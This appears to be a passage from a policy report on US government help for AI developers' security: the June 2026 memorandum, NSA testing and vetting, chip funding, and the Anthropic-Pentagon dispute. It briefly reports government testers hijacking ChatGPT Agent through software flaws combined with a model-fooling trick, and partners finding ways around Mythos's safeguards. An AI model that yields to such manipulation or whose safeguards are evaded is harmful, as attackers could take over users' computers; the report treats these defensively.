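Agencies can also help AI developers without going through a startup. They can warn a developer about an attack, test its defences, or buy its models on condition that it guards them well. In the United States this has been official policy since 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security.

### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

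The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but one paragraph covers protecting AI companies' own technology. It gave the NSA and the heads of defence, energy and intelligence 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage practice attacks, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres. They may also join in security research that companies could not do alone.

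The memorandum covers much of what Nevo wanted from a national sprint towards SL5. But it sets no target security level and no timetable for practice attacks, and no company has to take part.

Officials also had 90 days to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. It should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Analysts would use such facilities to run finished models on secret data, which is close to the use RAND intended for its secure data centre.

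A third order requires agencies to change how they buy AI so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the previous policy had made agencies dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

The memorandum also creates a reserve of AI experts from outside government. For example, a specialist in AI chips could spend a month helping the NSA test a data centre without joining the civil service. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies or security startups, so the government will need strict rules about which competitors' secrets they may see.

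| Order | Deadline | Public progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for high-security computing | 3 September | No published roadmap apparent |
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Secret |
| Faster buying from several suppliers | 3 October | Eight companies on classified networks, but those agreements came first |
| Security partnerships with AI companies | 3 October | No list of partners or results apparent |
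| Reserve of outside experts | 3 October | No members apparent |

Some of this work may have happened in secret. The best independent check is the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers the administration's wider AI plan up to 27 August, a week before the first deadlines. It found much more paperwork than construction. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for data centres, and a company was negotiating a lease at Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina, but none of the planned data centres was finished.

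### The $9 billion for chips

In May 2026, news reports said that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. Congress still had to agree to it. The administration was moving another $800 million from other uses to buy computing capacity sooner. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* traces the $9 billion figure to The Information and The New York Times. The New York Times article, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), attributes the amount to current and former officials.

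There is no clear public evidence that Congress has since approved the request, so the $9 billion is a credible figure for what the agencies requested but not for what they have spent.

The money would help agencies use AI rather than help companies protect it. Part of it would pay for sites that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The agencies' classified networks never connect to the public internet and run mostly in separate Amazon data centres. Building new data centres would take a long time even with the money.

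More government computing also means more copies of model weights in government hands. The agencies are good at guarding secrets, but the NSA lost EternalBlue, and a developer would have to trust them not to lose its weights too. But an order this large would give the agencies even more influence over chipmakers than Britain's supercomputer purchase.

### What an investor cannot offer

An intelligence agency may learn of an attack before it happens. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which foreign spies discuss bribing a night technician at an AI company's data centre. No investor could supply that information. But if the company dismisses the technician the next day, the spies may realise that somebody is reading their messages. The NSA may therefore give only a vague warning to recheck contractors, which is of little use to a company with 400 contractors. It helps if a few of the company's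 staff have security clearances, so that the NSA can tell them the details.

Agencies can also check staff against secret records. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees who could reach its weights or the systems around them, and two are spies. If the check catches one spy and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 21 people, 20 of them innocent. The company may not be allowed to see the evidence, and an innocent employee can't answer a secret accusation. Moving all 21 away from the weights while somebody investigates would be fairer than dismissing them.

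Government attackers can test security more realistically than a commercial firm can, because they know how foreign agencies work and have secret tools. Matching the strength of RAND's SL4 attacker would take up to $10 million and 100 specialists per developer. Testing five developers would therefore cost up to $50 million, about half of In-Q-Tel's yearly public funding. The specialists may be harder to find than the money, since the NSA would have to take 500 of them off other work.

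If the team gets in through a secret software flaw, the NSA has to choose between reporting the flaw and keeping it for its own use. The NSA and the developer should therefore agree before the test that the developer will be told about everything the team used.

Finally, a government can refuse to buy a model unless its developer reaches a certain security level. The memorandum takes a step toward this by ordering basic AI security practices for national security agencies and ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet requirements, but it does not make SL4 or SL5 a condition of purchase.

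A purchase condition must cover every copy of the weights. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the copy on a classified network and a 20 per cent chance of stealing the one in the developer's commercial data centre. If the chances are independent, the thief gets at least one copy with a probability of

1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 20.8 per cent.

Making the classified copy ten times safer reduces the overall risk only to 20.1 per cent, while halving the risk to the commercial copy instead reduces it to 10.9 per cent. But agencies care most about the copy they use, and a company with many other customers might give up the government contract rather than change how it serves those customers.

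### Testing models and testing security

Most of the published government work tests a model's behaviour rather than its developer's security. A model that always refuses to write malicious code would do well on such a test, even if its developer's security were weak enough for a spy to copy its weights.

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. In 2024 the centre, the FBI, the NCSC and other allied agencies published advice on deploying AI systems securely. They recommended that organisations keep model weights in isolated storage and use hardware protection where possible. The advice is sensible, but it was public, and the agencies did not check who followed it.

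The NSA now lists the centre on its website as the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Its stated goals are to find and counter weaknesses in AI systems, work with industry and promote good practice. The centre counts theft among the threats, but the page reports no results from its work.

The NSA has taken on more testing of models. An executive order of 2 June directed it to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, and invited developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency wants access to every model, but that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

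The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment with Britain's AISI of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, according to the Wilson Center. CAISI also agreed with three American developers to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

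CAISI has done at least one piece of work closer to developers' security. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick that fooled the model could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find problems a leading company missed, though attacking a user's session is very different from stealing model weights.

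| Body | Known tests of models | Known work on developers' security |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified tests of cyber abilities | Published advice, and partnerships with unknown results |
| CAISI | Evaluations of Chinese models, and agreements to test American ones before release | Found flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
| AISI | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Helped to issue the January 2026 call on secure AI infrastructure |

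None of the three appears to have published a test in which its staff tried to steal a developer's weights. They might have run such tests privately, and a developer would have good reason to keep the results secret.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that works closely with a government may find it hard to refuse the government's other demands. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models, except for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, says Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The company refused on 26 February.

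Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and gave Pentagon staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

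Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August the California court found that the company's products posed no meaningful security threat and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a different law, the supply chain security act of 2018.

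The government's main argument is that soldiers cannot depend on a tool whose maker decides what it will do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority held that the president and the Secretary of War, not a supplier, must weigh such risks. The June memorandum takes the same position, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without approval, disable or change an AI system they depend on.

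On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. Four technology trade associations supported the company earlier in the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

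The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the government.

The Pentagon's worry about restrictions is a good reason to buy from other companies, and in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". The worry is a weaker reason to use a label that customers normally read as a warning about spies or sabotage. If the government also uses the label in contract disputes, AI developers will learn less from it about whether a security supplier's product is safe.

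The dispute also shows that the government and an AI company can depend on each other. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, partly because it could run on the older chips the agency had. In May officials were finishing a contract that omitted the "any lawful use" clause and banned using the model on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Buying from several suppliers would make the government less dependent on each of them, but it would also make it harder for each company to refuse later demands.

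A dispute over terms could harm security if the agencies stopped warning the company about attacks. A foreign state that stole Claude's weights would be just as dangerous whether or not Anthropic had a Pentagon contract. The White House orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, but it allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing and sharing threat intelligence. It would be safer to keep that help separate from purchasing, with its own staff and budget, so that a company never has to change its terms of use to get a warning.

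### Findings the public cannot see

The memorandum has a classified annex, the NSA's tests are classified, and so was its planned contract with Anthropic. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of weaknesses would help thieves and details of a warning could expose its source. But it also means outsiders have to trust both the agency and the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting what powerful AI systems produce on "institutional faith" alone. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties, and the secret annex makes that claim hard to disprove.

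Companies have their own reason for wanting secrecy. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Even if the restriction was justified, a developer that sees a reported weakness lead to lost sales may report less next time. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Pentagon.

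An agency could publish useful test results without helping attackers. A year after each test, it could state which RAND level the testers had matched, how many weeks they had, whether they reached the weights, and whether the developer had since fixed the problem. If naming companies would discourage them from taking part, the agency could publish combined figures instead, though with only about five developers, readers might guess which was which.

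### Speed, cost, reach and accountability

An agency can pass a warning to an AI company in a day, while a product backed by In-Q-Tel may take years to develop and then need a pilot of 12 to 18 months. But direct work can also be slow. New facilities take years, and the Wilson Center notes that a government contracting cycle can last twice as long as the gap between a young company's funding rounds.

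| | Direct work with AI companies | Investment in startups |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for a warning, perhaps months for a test, years for a building | Usually years |
| Cost | Up to $10 million for one strong test, billions for facilities | A few million dollars per company, some of which may come back |
| Reach | A few large domestic developers, but every part of their security | Anyone who buys the product, but only the weaknesses it addresses |
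| Accountability | Courts can review some decisions, but tests and contracts are often secret | Public accounts show some spending, but some holdings are secret |

The choice between direct government help and investment in security startups probably depends most on which developers each can reach. The NSA can examine one developer's staff, buildings and software together, so it may notice a forgotten backup that a startup's product was never meant to protect. However, the memorandum offers this help to protect American technology. A French developer such as Mistral would have to ask its own government for help, but it could buy the same security product as OpenAI.

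Accountability is poor both for In-Q-Tel's investments and for direct government work with AI companies. In-Q-Tel's tax filings let German estimate what it had invested, while nobody outside government can estimate what the NSA spends on helping AI companies. But Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and make it produce its reasons, which the California judge described as a "slim" record, whereas a startup that In-Q-Tel turns down gets no such hearing. According to the Wilson Center, government auditors also found that four agencies, including the one that runs central purchasing, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI contracts.

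Investors can also use findings from direct work to decide what to fund. If NSA testers found that they could open servers at three developers without setting off an alarm, In-Q-Tel could look for a company that makes better enclosures, and its new agreement with the Pentagon might help it find a unit willing to try them. This would require the NSA to share its findings with In-Q-Tel, with the developers' consent.
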